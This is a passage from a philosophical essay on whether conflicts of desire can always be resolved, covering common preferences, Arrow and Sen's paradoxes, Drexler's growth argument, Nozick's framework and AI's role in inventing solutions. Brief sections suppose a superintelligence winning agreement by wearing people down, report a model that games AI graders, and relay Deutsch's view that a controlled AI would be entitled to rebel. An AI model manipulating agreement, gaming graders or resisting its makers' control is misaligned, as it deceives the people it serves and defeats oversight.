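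### The claim that a solution always exists

Sarah Fitz-Claridge goes much further. She and the physicist David Deutsch founded Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes coercing children. Its critics asked what happens when a parent and a child want different things. In *Solving problems takes creativity* (1995), she answers that they should look for something neither knew of before that both prefer to their original ideas. The movement called this a common preference. If someone then suggested going back to the child's original idea, the child would refuse, because the new one is better.

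Alan Forrester, a follower of Deutsch's philosophy, argues in *Common preferences are possible* (Conjectures and Refutations) that people confuse finding a common preference with compromise. Two people who compromise may settle on an idea that both think is worse than what they started with. They find a common preference only if they change their minds so that neither has any criticism of the new idea.

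In Taking Children Seriously's *A discussion about whether problems are solvable* (1997), Fitz-Claridge argues that whenever two people want different things, there is something both would prefer to what they first wanted. She reasons that people can create options that did not exist when the disagreement began, and that they can change their preferences, as they do whenever they learn anything. Following Deutsch, she also holds that no problem is insoluble in principle, although solving it may take knowledge that nobody has yet. If two people fail to find a solution, they may have been trying to win instead of trying to solve the problem, some irrationality may have got in the way, or they may not have created the necessary knowledge in time.

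In her most original argument, she says the best explanation of why people have solved so many problems is that every problem is soluble. She does not infer from people's past success that they will solve all their problems. Her reasoning is that if people could solve only 53% of their problems, we would need to know why it was 53% and not some other proportion, and why those problems had solutions and the rest had none. She thinks these questions don't arise if every problem is soluble.

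This argument is weaker than it looks, because each conflict can have its own reason for being solvable or not, just as each equation does. Among the whole numbers, *x*² = 4 has a solution and *x*² = 5 has none, and nobody feels that the world would make more sense if every equation had one. Follett and the other reader could both be comfortable because air can come in through another window. Ben can't eat meat in a world where nobody eats meat, because that would be a contradiction. Reasons like these would determine what proportion of conflicts can be solved, and that proportion would need no further explanation.

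Fitz-Claridge has better arguments. People are bad at telling which conflicts are hopeless, and parents often report being sure that no solution was possible and then finding one easily. Believing that a conflict is hopeless can also make it hopeless. A father who privately decides to use force if an hour of discussion fails has made a threat before the discussion begins, and Fitz-Claridge thinks the threat prevents a solution. These are good reasons to keep looking for a solution, but not to believe that one always exists.

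### Narveson's objections

In the 1997 discussion, the philosopher Jan Narveson called the argument "very misleading". He imagined himself and another driver, Smith, arriving at a junction. He would most like to cross at once, but he lets Smith go first because he would rather wait than crash. He gets an acceptable outcome, but not the one he most prefers.

Fitz-Claridge replied that if he really preferred to cross at once, he would, as reckless drivers do. Given everything he knows, she argued, he prefers to wait, and his wish to cross is idle, like wishing for a million pounds. She counts a conflict as unsolved only if somebody has two opposing "active" ideas, like two computer programs sending opposite commands to the same printer.

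Fitz-Claridge is surely right that a driver who waits at a junction has no great unsolved problem. But if a preference is whatever someone chooses in the circumstances, then a man who hands his wallet to a robber at knifepoint prefers to hand it over. She can distinguish the two cases, because the robbed man still actively wants to keep his money, while the driver has stopped wanting to cross. Whether a solution is real then depends on whether anyone still has an objection to it, which is harder to observe than what people choose.

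Narveson next pointed out that people with the same desires can still fail to fulfil them. Sally and George both like the beach and the cinema and want to go together, but unless they make some arrangement, one may end up at the beach and the other at the cinema. Fitz-Claridge answered that making the arrangement is a problem like any other, and an unusually easy one because they already agree. Her answer seems right, and it doesn't weaken her position.

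His next example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by turning on the other, but both do badly if both do it. Smith and Jones would each most like to beat the other up and take his money. If they both try, they both end up injured and about as poor as before. If they leave each other alone, they do better, but each gets only his second choice. Fitz-Claridge answered that most people have no active wish to beat anyone up, and that the rational response to such a dilemma is to look for new options and better preferences. In her view, describing a real relationship as a prisoner's dilemma excludes, by definition, people's ability to do either.

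Creating a new option that everyone prefers is a good way to resolve a conflict among friends, but it is a less convincing answer for two hostile countries that each want to be the only one with missiles. They can create new options, such as inspections that let both disarm without fear of cheating. But each would still rather be the only armed country, so inspections give both of them their second choice. They would have a common preference only if they stopped wanting to dominate each other, and even an ingenious inspection scheme doesn't ensure that.

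Narveson also gave the example of a chicken that does not agree to become soup. He likes chicken soup, and the chicken can do nothing about it. Fitz-Claridge replied that if this was a metaphor for how he dealt with other people, it left something to be desired, and she asked why he seemed to put children in the same category as chickens. Her reply is fair as a defense of children, but it doesn't address the chicken's case. A solution may well exist, such as soup made from meat grown from cells, but the chicken can't suggest it and Narveson has no need to look for it. The weaker side in a conflict gains nothing from a possible solution unless the stronger side is willing to look for one.

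### Options that nobody has listed

Deutsch applies the same ideas to politics in the "Choices" chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Theories of choice, including Arrow's, are usually about how to choose the best option from a list. According to *The Beginning of Infinity — Notes and Review*, Deutsch thinks that making a decision means creating new options, not selecting from existing ones by a formula. Law Department Management Blog, which is for people who manage company lawyers, presents this as his way out of Arrow's theorem.

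Fitz-Claridge had made the same complaint about game theory, using the example of a farmer. Given the farmer's fields and the prices of alfalfa and rape seed, an economist can calculate how much of each he should sow. But the farmer might realise that the neighbourhood needs a multi-storey car park, or that environmentalists would pay him to turn the land into a nature reserve. No calculation about the two crops would have suggested a car park. In psychology, *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making* argued in 1993 that research on decisions had largely overlooked how options come to be on the list, although its own theory covered how people screen options out, not how they think of them.

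On the island, suppose somebody proposes a Hidden City. Chloe keeps the third of the land she would have had under the Split. Ben builds his city underground, beneath the other two thirds, and Ana has forest above it. Ana and Ben each get twice as much space as under the Split. Both score the plan at 9, since she will have to put up with a few air vents and he would have liked a skyline. Chloe still scores it at 3, because Ana and Ben will live just as they would have under the Split.

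The Hidden City is a Pareto improvement on the Split, with a total of 21 against the Split's 17, and no voting rule could have picked it from the original four plans. But the settlers still have to choose. Ana and Chloe each prefer the Wilderness to the Hidden City by a point, so the Wilderness beats it in a majority vote. The Hidden City beats the City, the City beats the Congregation, and the Congregation beats the Wilderness, so the votes still go in a circle. If Chloe's feelings are twice as strong as the others', the Hidden City and the Congregation tie at 24.

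Deutsch's solution therefore depends on how good the new option is. If all three settlers preferred a new plan to every other, any method that respected unanimity would choose it, and it would hardly matter that Arrow's theorem still applied to the rest of the ranking. Otherwise they would still disagree, but over five plans instead of four. Deutsch is right that the theorem leaves out the invention of new options, but his solution also requires that invention can always produce a unanimous favourite.

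The Hidden City is not quite a common preference, even for Ana and Ben, because each still gives their own first plan a 10. Fitz-Claridge might say that a whole island of forest, or of city, became an idle daydream once they knew who else was coming. That is easier to believe of Ana and Ben, who each lose one point, than of Chloe.

Follett would ask why Chloe makes her demand. Perhaps Chloe fears for Ben's soul and mainly wants him to have a fair chance of being saved. Then she might be much happier if the Hidden City had a chapel and Ben agreed to listen to her for an hour every Sunday. But if she wants the whole island to obey God's law because she thinks obedience is right, whether or not it does Ben any good, she has no deeper desire that a clever plan could satisfy.

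### When somebody's desire has to change

For more than two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. It was reasonable to call the problem "not solved yet" until 1837, when the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. The task is fairly easy with two marks on the ruler, but allowing them changes the original problem.

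Inventing new options cannot resolve some conflicts of desire. If Ben wants to eat meat and Ana wants nobody to eat it, their conflict can end only if one of them comes to want something else. Fitz-Claridge would accept this, since she thinks people's preferences can always change. But the ability to invent new options, which is the more attractive half of her argument, does not help in these cases.

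Deutsch defends the possibility of such changes in a passage of *The Fabric of Reality* that ChrisCruise (2010) presented to a forum of utilitarians in *Utilitarianisms fatal flaw*. Deutsch argues that we choose our preferences and give moral explanations when we change them. A utilitarian who only wants to satisfy preferences cannot express those explanations. He could suppose that a master preference controls all the changes, but then that preference could never change. Deutsch thinks this doesn't fit the facts, because it is hard to name an inborn desire that people have not sometimes overridden for moral reasons.

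The utilitarians were mostly unpersuaded. One replied that we don't have total control over our preferences. Brian Tomasik, who thinks that moral views express emotions, argued that if you keep asking someone "why?", the answer eventually has to be "just because". If he is right, however patiently Ana and Ben explained themselves to each other, their explanations could end in different "just because" answers.

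Deutsch can deny that explanations stop anywhere. But even if every desire can change for a good reason, it doesn't follow that one of the parties to a conflict always has a good reason to change. And the changes that do happen might not end the conflict. Ana might convince Ben that eating meat is wrong on the same evening that he convinces her it is harmless and delicious, and they would then have the same conflict with their positions swapped.

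Fitz-Claridge's claim is also very hard to test. When people fail to find a solution, she can always say that they were irrational or needed more knowledge, so no failure can refute the claim. Deutsch and Fitz-Claridge both admire Popper, who required a scientific theory to rule something out. They could fairly answer that failing to find a solution never proves that none exists, whereas finding one refutes the claim that a particular conflict has none. This makes solubility a reasonable working assumption. It can also be cruel, because people who assume a solution always exists are tempted to blame whoever failed to find it. Fitz-Claridge complains that some people who claim to follow her movement call a child or a spouse irrational merely for refusing a discussion.

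Even a real solution may come too late. Forrester suggests that people who run out of time should use a method everyone accepts, such as tossing a coin, to choose among the options nobody has criticised. He quotes Deutsch's 2002 claim that progress does not rely on "any particular problem being solved by any particular time". Companies often fail while the economy grows, and lines of research fail while science advances. This is true, but overall progress does not help a patient who dies while his doctors are looking for a second dose of medicine.

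Delay also tends to favor one side. If Ben keeps eating meat while he and Ana look for a common preference, he already has what he wants and has little reason to hurry. So they need a rule about whether he eats meat in the meantime, and they may disagree about that too.

### Inventions that a computer can check

A machine that invented quickly might shorten these delays, and machines can now solve problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The problem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

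The checking matters as much as the ideas. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians used to check and recheck a proof by hand, and a tiny error could still invalidate it. With a proof checker, a machine can try any number of strange ideas at little risk, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step. Mathematicians can know that the result is correct without trusting the machine or even following its reasoning.

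In the island dispute, engineers could calculate whether the roof of the Hidden City would bear the weight of a forest, and a machine could test a million designs until one passed. But no such calculation would show whether the plan resolved the conflict between the settlers.

### What would check a solution to a conflict

An option resolves a conflict if the people involved prefer it, so the obvious way to check is to ask them. This works well when their desires stay the same. Follett and the other reader could tell within minutes whether they were comfortable, and neither had reason to doubt the other's answer.

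Asking is less reliable when the solution involves changing what somebody wants. Fitz-Claridge gives an example in a 2022 page on Taking Children Seriously, which explains why the movement dropped the phrase "common preference". Parents who are looking for one sometimes argue with a child until the child gives up and stops asking. Because the child doesn't cry or look especially glum, the parents sincerely believe that they have solved the problem. Fitz-Claridge admits that she often made this mistake herself and saw it clearly only in 2018, when she asked for criticism and received it.

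A superintelligence that talked to Chloe could be in the same position as those parents. Suppose it proposes a plan and discusses it with her for a week, after which she scores it at 10. She may have learned something that changed her mind, or she may have run out of replies. If its makers had trained it to obtain agreement, either result would count as a success. The settlers could take the sensible precaution of asking Chloe again a year later, or asking her friends what they think has happened to her. But they would still be relying on a judge whom the machine had influenced, whereas a proof doesn't influence Lean.

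*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI performs when human judgement is the only check, although it concerns research and not conflicts between people. It tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. In the final test, models had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs with scores at least two points apart. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

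Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best model and the researchers is larger than this margin. Baig and colleagues think future models could close this gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Commenters on *TASTE* raised reasonable doubts about the comparison, including that the researchers could discuss their scores while the models could not, and that neither had long to think.

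Models seem better at proposing ideas than at judging them. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. About three in five of the larger models' proposals were useful, but the models were worse at identifying which of their own proposals were good.

The results for unusual ideas are less encouraging. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that researchers went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models had found weaker directions rather than opportunities people had missed. The settlers would need an unusual idea, because Fitz-Claridge defines a common preference as an idea that nobody had before.

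They would also need a machine that understood what they wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what its user wants it to do. This is one commentator's opinion of one model. If it is accurate, the model is good at inventing solutions but weak at finding the want behind a demand, which Follett would have it do first.

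AI may still be able to help resolve conflicts. The settlers can judge plans for themselves, so a machine that proposed fifty plans might be useful even if it couldn't identify the best one. They could review fifty in a few evenings, but if the machine produced a million, they would have to rely on its judgement to choose which ones they saw.

### A creative machine as another party

Deutsch would not expect today's AI to solve such problems. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that machines like chess engines have improved because programmers confined them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A creative thinker has no fixed goal, because objectives are ideas like any others, and it creates and improves them as it thinks. A machine that thought this way could learn chess, but it could also decline to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one,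 or invent another game. Nobody could write a test in advance for what it ought to produce.

He concludes that such a machine would be a person and should have the rights that people have. If its makers tried to control it with rewards and punishments, it would be entitled to rebel, like any slave. He also holds that human brains can think anything such a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. If so, a superintelligence could resolve only the conflicts that people could eventually resolve themselves, though it could do so sooner. That would matter greatly to the patient waiting for medicine.

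The Navier–Stokes solution counts against part of this. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that to create a thinking machine, programmers would have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. AI companies kept training models this way, and OpenAI has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. So a machine can invent something important without being a person in Deutsch's sense. He could answer that people chose the problem, and that success meant a proof that Lean accepted.

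If the settlers use a machine that has to be given a goal, they must choose one. They could ask for the plan with the largest total score, a plan that nobody scores below 5, or a plan that each of them sincerely says is better than their own. The choice matters a great deal, and Ana, Ben and Chloe may well disagree about it. If the machine can choose its own goals, it will have preferences about the island too. It might be wiser and kinder than any of them, but its scores would then have to be added to the table with theirs.

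## Whether abundance and separate communities would let everyone have their way

A machine that never found a plan to suit all three settlers might still make them so rich that they no longer needed one. People fight over land and money partly because these are scarce, and over laws and customs partly because they have to live together. Abundance would reduce the first kind of conflict, and living in separate communities would reduce the second. Some writers hope that advanced AI will bring enough of both for nearly everyone to live as they like.

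### Fighting over a fortune

When two parties divide a fixed amount of wealth, one can gain only what the other loses. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that very rapid growth would change this, even if the parties still had to divide the resulting wealth. Suppose total wealth today is 1 and each party has half. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other has only 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100, which is 200 times what it started with. After growth on that scale, both parties would be far better off under almost any division.

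Taking the larger share would also be dangerous. Suppose a party can accept an equal share of the thousandfold growth and get 500, or fight for 90% and get 900 if the fight goes well. If the fight goes badly, the war wipes out the growth and the party keeps the 0.5 it already had. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much the party values extra wealth. Drexler mostly assumes that value is the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

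Going from 0.5 to 500 takes almost ten doublings, and going on to 900 adds only about 0.85 of another. The party would therefore be staking ten doublings to win less than one. If *p* is the chance that the fight goes badly, fighting pays only when

(1 − *p*) × 0.85 > *p* × 9.97

which means when *p* is below about 8%. But if value is proportional to wealth, so that every extra unit is worth as much as the last, the party is staking 499.5 to win 400. Fighting then pays whenever the risk is below about 44%.

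The same calculation for other rates of growth gives these limits:

| Growth in total wealth | Highest risk worth taking if value is logarithmic | Highest risk worth taking if value is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 times | 4% | 44% |

Growth makes a party with logarithmic values steadily more cautious. It makes a party with proportional values somewhat more cautious, but no amount of growth brings that party's limit below 44%.

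Drexler thinks the logarithm, if anything, overstates people's greed, since most would be much keener to double an ordinary income than an enormous windfall. In a talk on the same subject, Drexler (2018) concluded that each party does best by aiming for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others. He suggested that governments work out such divisions in advance as contingency plans, so that when growth arrived, everyone would already know that fighting over the South China Sea was pointless.

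The argument depends, as Drexler says, on people facing the whole expansion as a single decision. At 3.5% a year, roughly the usual rate for the world economy, thousandfold growth takes about 200 years, and people don't decide whether to go to war based on what they might gain that far ahead. The argument also depends on a failed fight destroying the growth. If the loser could still expect a tenth of the enlarged total, the highest risk of losing that a party with logarithmic values would accept would rise from 8% to 27%. A party that expected its AI to win quickly and with little damage might accept those odds.

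Parties might also fight out of fear, even if greed gave them no reason to. Each might attack because it expected the other to, or build weapons for its own defence that the other mistook for preparations for an attack. Drexler believes technology will allow defences that are useless for attack, so that one party's wealth need not threaten another's security. Much of his argument depends on this claim, which he says needs more investigation.

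### Who would still want to fight

Most everyday desires are at least as easy to satisfy as the logarithm implies. A second bathroom is worth less than the first, and few people want a ninth. Drexler adds that information makes up a growing part of what people want, and one person can have a film or a design without taking it from anyone else.

Desires for which value is proportional to wealth are often moral. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible values the nine-hundredth happy planet just as much as the first. The same goes for someone who wants to save as many souls as possible, or to keep as much land as possible free of people. The prospect of growth restrains them less than it restrains someone who wants a yacht, though they may want nothing for themselves and many have moral objections to starting a war.

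People who care only about their share of the total have even less reason to avoid fighting. Such a party has 50% if it shares equally and 90% if it fights and wins. If the war wipes out the growth for both sides, it still has 50%, so it risks nothing it cares about. Drexler suggests getting round this by making everyone richer without changing their order. Billionaires would build starships, while the global poor would have only orbital spacecraft. That would suit billionaires who want to stay ahead, but not a poor man who wants to overtake them. Still, hardly anyone cares only about rank, so the poor man would probably accept the spacecraft.

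The third group are people who object to how others live. Suppose a machine builds the settlers a second island, as large as the first. Ben moves there and covers it with his city, which he scores at 10. Ana and Chloe take half the first island each, and Ana scores this at 8. Chloe has more land than the Split would have given her, but she still scores the arrangement at 3, for the same reason she scored the Hidden City at 3. A third island would raise Ana's score to 10 and give Chloe a whole island under her religious rule, but Chloe's score would still be 3. She might even lower it, because the more room and wealth Ben's city has, the more people will live there in a way she believes is wrong.

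### Many utopias under one set of rules

Ana, Ben and Chloe, each on a separate island, would have a small version of what Robert Nozick recommends in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argues that no single community could be best for everybody, so a utopia must consist of many utopias. Any group may found a community and set its rules. Anyone may join a community that accepts them or leave one they dislike, and nobody may force a way of life on anyone else. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework and identifies it with the minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud.

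The communities need not be liberal. One could ban certain books, restrict its members' sex lives or make them share all their income, and a member would have no right to stay and keep his earnings. Nozick thinks a nation may not impose such rules, because its citizens don't have to meet the people they disapprove of. In a small community, members can't avoid one another, so how one of them behaves affects how the rest live. He admits he doesn't know what to say about a village street where most people are offended by public nudity, or by mixed-race couples holding hands.

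He also has an argument for people who believe that a single community would be best for everyone. He thinks human beings are too complicated for anyone to work out by thought alone what that community is like, and he asks the reader to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. Under the framework, people try out communities, leave or alter the ones that go badly, and copy the ones that go well. If one community is best for everyone, people would find it this way and join it voluntarily.

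### Leaving, knowing and growing up

In the thought experiment behind the framework, people create worlds by imagining them and can leave freely. Real people have jobs and families that make leaving harder. Bader points out that unless members could have left easily, a community's lasting a long time doesn't show that they are content. A village may look stable because everyone is happy or because nobody can afford to leave. He suggests that a state might have to do more than Nozick's minimal state does, for example by making it cheaper to move. Great wealth would help, since it could pay for everyone's journey and a new house.

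Money would not settle every question about leaving. Nozick mentions a man whose community paid for his education because he promised to use it there, and another who would be abandoning his family. A community may also change after someone has lived in it for forty years, and telling her to leave then is much harsher than telling her not to join in the first place. Nozick suggests that people joining a community insist on a contract that compensates them for such changes. But Bader points out that Nozick's general theory of rights would also let a community hold members to a promise to stay, even though the framework is supposed to provide communities that people want to be in now.

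People also have to know what else is available, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant. This problem is hardest to solve when the members are children. Nozick says that someone must make sure they learn about the range of alternatives, but he acknowledges that their parents may think it important that they never hear about the sexually free community a hundred miles away. Chloe's island is no longer quite the community she wanted if it has to teach its children about Ben's city, but if it doesn't teach them, their right to leave is of little use because they don't know there is anywhere to go.

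AI could make both problems worse. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) revisits Nozick's proposal with advanced AI in mind and describes communities whose AI systems screen all information that crosses the border. Eventually a state might not need to lock anyone in, because it could manufacture members with values that kept them from ever wanting to leave. Nozick's rule against imagining such inhabitants applies only to his thought experiment, not to real governments.

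Nozick defines a community as a utopia for its members if none of them would rather live in another one that they think would last. Bader points out that a community could meet this definition by brainwashing or killing the members who disagreed. To rule this out, Nozick's framework needs a standard for how people may come to be content, as well as a way of finding out whether they are. His theory of individual rights provides such a standard, but he wanted the case for the framework to stand without it.

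### Ordinary values near home, exotic values far away

Stratified utopia, a proposal from 2025, would separate kinds of value, rather than communities, by distance. Most people's ordinary values concern things close to them in space and time, such as their children, their friends and the places they know. More exotic values, such as creating as much happiness as possible, require enormous resources, but they can be satisfied almost as well in another galaxy as on Earth, and almost as well in a billion years as in this century. The proposal therefore gives nearby resources to ordinary values and distant ones to exotic values.

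Suppose one party values everything near Earth at 100 points and everything far away at 1, and another party has the opposite priorities. If they split each region equally, each party gets 50.5 points. If the first takes everything near Earth and the second takes everything far away, each gets 100 points out of a possible 101. Both then have nearly everything they want without changing their priorities.

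In the fullest version, Earth would remain recognisable, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people would live for centuries, and beyond them, others would have redesigned bodies or live in computer simulations. The most distant galaxies might contain only matter arranged to produce the most intense pleasure possible. This arrangement would satisfy some of the people who would still be willing to fight despite growth. For example, a utilitarian who values every happy planet equally could give up the Milky Way with little loss, because there are so many other galaxies.

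But that works only if the utilitarian has those galaxies to herself. If someone else wants to fill the same galaxies with minds that do mathematics and feel nothing, each of them values every extra galaxy as much as the last, and the 44% limit applies again. The proposal also depends on people pursuing their exotic values away from home, but someone might want to become half machine and live in Paris for ten thousand years.

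Some places can't be moved or copied either. Some religious Jews want to build a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the al-Aqsa Mosque stands, and many Muslims would regard the loss of the mosque as a catastrophe. Offering either side another planet wouldn't give them what they want. The same problem arises when people disagree about Earth as a whole. If one person thinks wild animals mostly suffer and wants to redesign nature, and another wants nature left alone, both may care about the animals that live here now.

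Distance helps even less when people care about what others do, wherever they do it. Someone who thinks it wrong to keep conscious beings in a simulation will still think so if the simulation is a billion light years away. The proposal includes barriers that stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones, so that people near Earth can live traditional lives without knowing what is happening elsewhere. This would spare them some distress, but it wouldn't give them what they want. If Chloe wants Ben to obey God's law and he doesn't, her desire is unfulfilled even if she never finds out. The barriers also conflict with Nozick's framework, since people can't choose freely among ways of life that are hidden from them.

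### Two readers and one book

Amartya Sen made the problem of desires about others' lives precise. Most people think each person should decide some matters alone. Sen's examples in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) include having white walls in your house and sleeping on your back or your belly. You should be free to choose how you sleep even if most of your neighbours want you on your back. Sen asked whether a society could respect even a very small amount of this freedom and also respect unanimous preferences.

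His best-known example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and failing that, would like to read it himself. According to Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, Lewd hopes reading it would give him some ideas for his love life.

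| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

It seems that Prude should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. Lewd should likewise decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. So a society that respects both men's freedom ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so a society that respects unanimity ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever option the society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

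Sen proved that this can happen under any method of ranking that meets three conditions. Two come from Arrow. Unrestricted domain requires the method to work whatever people prefer, and weak Pareto requires it to rank one option above another when everyone prefers the first. The third condition, minimal liberty, requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options that society must rank as that person does.

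No method that meets all three conditions can always avoid cycles. Sen's paradox doesn't depend on Arrow's independence condition, so dropping that condition doesn't resolve it. Minimal liberty also requires very little freedom, since letting two citizens choose their own wallpaper would satisfy it.

Some people hoped the paradox would disappear if the theory let each person describe the options differently. Prude might see "Lewd reads it" as an outrage, for example, while Lewd sees it as a quiet evening. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights and unanimity can conflict even then.

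Nozick replied that Sen had misunderstood what rights do. If you have a right to live in New York or in Massachusetts and you choose Massachusetts, you rule out the worlds where you live in New York, rather than making society rank them lower. In his view people first exercise their rights, which removes some options, and a social ranking is useful only for choosing among those that remain, if any do. Once Prude exercises his right not to read the book and Lewd exercises his right to read it, there is nothing left to choose between.

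This gets rid of the cycle, and it seems a more natural account of rights than Sen's, because Lewd isn't voting on what would be best for society when he picks up the book. But unless the two men strike a bargain, Lewd reads the book, even though both would have preferred that Prude read it. Nozick has in effect decided that rights should take priority when they conflict with unanimity. That may be correct, but someone who defines a better world as one that everybody prefers can't accept it.

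Saari and Petron (2006) propose limiting the rights instead. They would let a person decide a matter alone only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to other people. Each reader's choice seems to harm the other in this way. If Lewd reads the book when nobody would have, Prude gets his last choice instead of his first. If Prude doesn't read the book when he otherwise would have, Lewd also gets his last choice instead of his first. They are right that the cycle arises because each man minds so much what the other does. But a rule like theirs is risky if hurt feelings count as harm, because the more a man hates what his neighbour reads, the more say he gets over it.

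Separating the two men would not help. Prude could join a village that bans the book, and Lewd could read it in a town that doesn't, but that is still the outcome Prude likes least. Because the framework guarantees both men their rights, it leads to a result that each of them would swap for another.

### Who would write and enforce the rules

Somebody has to decide what rights people have and protect them. Nozick gives this work to a central authority, which would mainly stop communities from invading one another. It would also settle disputes that they couldn't settle peacefully and enforce each person's right to leave. He asks who would choose this authority and how anyone could be sure that it did only its job, but says that he has nothing to add to what others have written about federations and the division of powers. A superintelligence might do the job fairly and tirelessly, but it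 might also be impossible to overrule.

The defensive technology Drexler hopes for would make the referee less necessary, because a community that nobody can conquer doesn't need protection from its neighbours. But nobody could rescue the people inside it either. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's essay, calls this the symmetry problem. The closed borders and information filters that keep an aggressive culture out also trap a community's own members, and opening them lets the aggressive culture in. Aggarwal thinks any solution would be a defence that keeps out only what is harmful, but says nobody knows whether this will be possible.

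Ramsahoye would make the communities join a democratic world federation, which would protect free movement and contain cultures that tried to take over others. A regime that used its independence to lock its people in could face non-violent intervention. These rules seem sensible, but applying them requires judgements that people will disagree about. If Chloe thinks that missionaries are a kindness and that advertisements from Ben's city are an invasion, and Ben thinks the reverse, the federation would have to enforce somebody's idea of harm to settle the dispute.

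Nozick expects most people with a vision of the ideal society to accept the framework anyway. He divides them into three groups. Existential utopians want their community to exist for those who like it. Missionary utopians want everyone to join, but only by choice. Both can support the framework, and the missionaries may expect to win everyone over under it, since they believe good and rational people will eventually agree with them. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern, and they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them.

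Bader defends the framework against the charge that it excludes this last group. It forbids them to conquer others but lets them live by their own principles. If Chloe is an imperialist, she can still have her island and her rule, and can share them with anyone who chooses to come. The framework can't promise her that anyone else will live as she wants. Bader argues that this is unavoidable, because desires about one's own community are the largest set that could all be fulfilled together, whatever people happened to want, without choosing arbitrarily among the rest. So if a utopia must be best for everyone in it, those are the desires it has to satisfy.

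Chloe could reply that she never agreed to judge the world by whether it was best for every person in it. She thinks it should be righteous, and that tolerating wickedness is itself wicked. Dworkin proposed ignoring desires like hers about Ben because they are external preferences. Ignoring them because they can't be combined with Ben's own desires is much the same, and she has no more reason to accept it. Bader grants part of this, agreeing that any set of rules for how communities live together, including Nozick's, imposes its ideals on people who would prefer different rules.

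Imposing the framework on Chloe would still leave her in control of her own life, while imposing the Congregation on Ben would take away his control of his. To most people that is a very good reason to choose the framework. But it assumes that each person's own life matters most to them, and Chloe cares at least as much about how Ben lives as about how she does.

Ramsahoye suggests that even cultures that want to take over the world might accept such an arrangement as a truce, since a secure territory is better than a war they could lose. Chloe might agree on those terms, and all three settlers could live in peace for a long time. But she would keep the agreement because she couldn't get anything better, and Ana and Ben would have to make sure she still couldn't for as long as her desires stayed the same.

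## Whether wiser people would come to want the same world

Ana and Ben would have to hold Chloe back only as long as she wanted what she wants now. People's desires change, often because they learn something. Some philosophers hope that if the settlers knew enough and thought hard enough, all three would want the same kind of island.

This hope starts from the fact that people often disagree because somebody has made a mistake. Many mistakes are about facts. Others are what Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, call "transparent" errors of reasoning, which people recognise once someone points them out. Ben might say that nobody should tell other people what to build, yet want a ban on tall buildings between his flat and the sea. A superintelligence could find both kinds of mistake faster than any human adviser. A person's idealised desires are those they would have after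 such corrections, if they were better informed, more consistent and more reflective. If everyone's idealised desires converged on the same things, "a better world" could mean the world that would satisfy those desires, even if people disagree about it today.

### The case for expecting agreement

Thousands of years of argument haven't produced this convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human brains may be unsuited to philosophy. In a passage that Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, he compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", meaning that they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, their disagreement is weak evidence about what better minds would conclude, just as twenty different answers from a class of six-year-olds don't show that a long division problem has no answer. This weakens an argument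 against convergence, but to expect better minds to agree, we also need a reason to think that moral questions have answers they could find.

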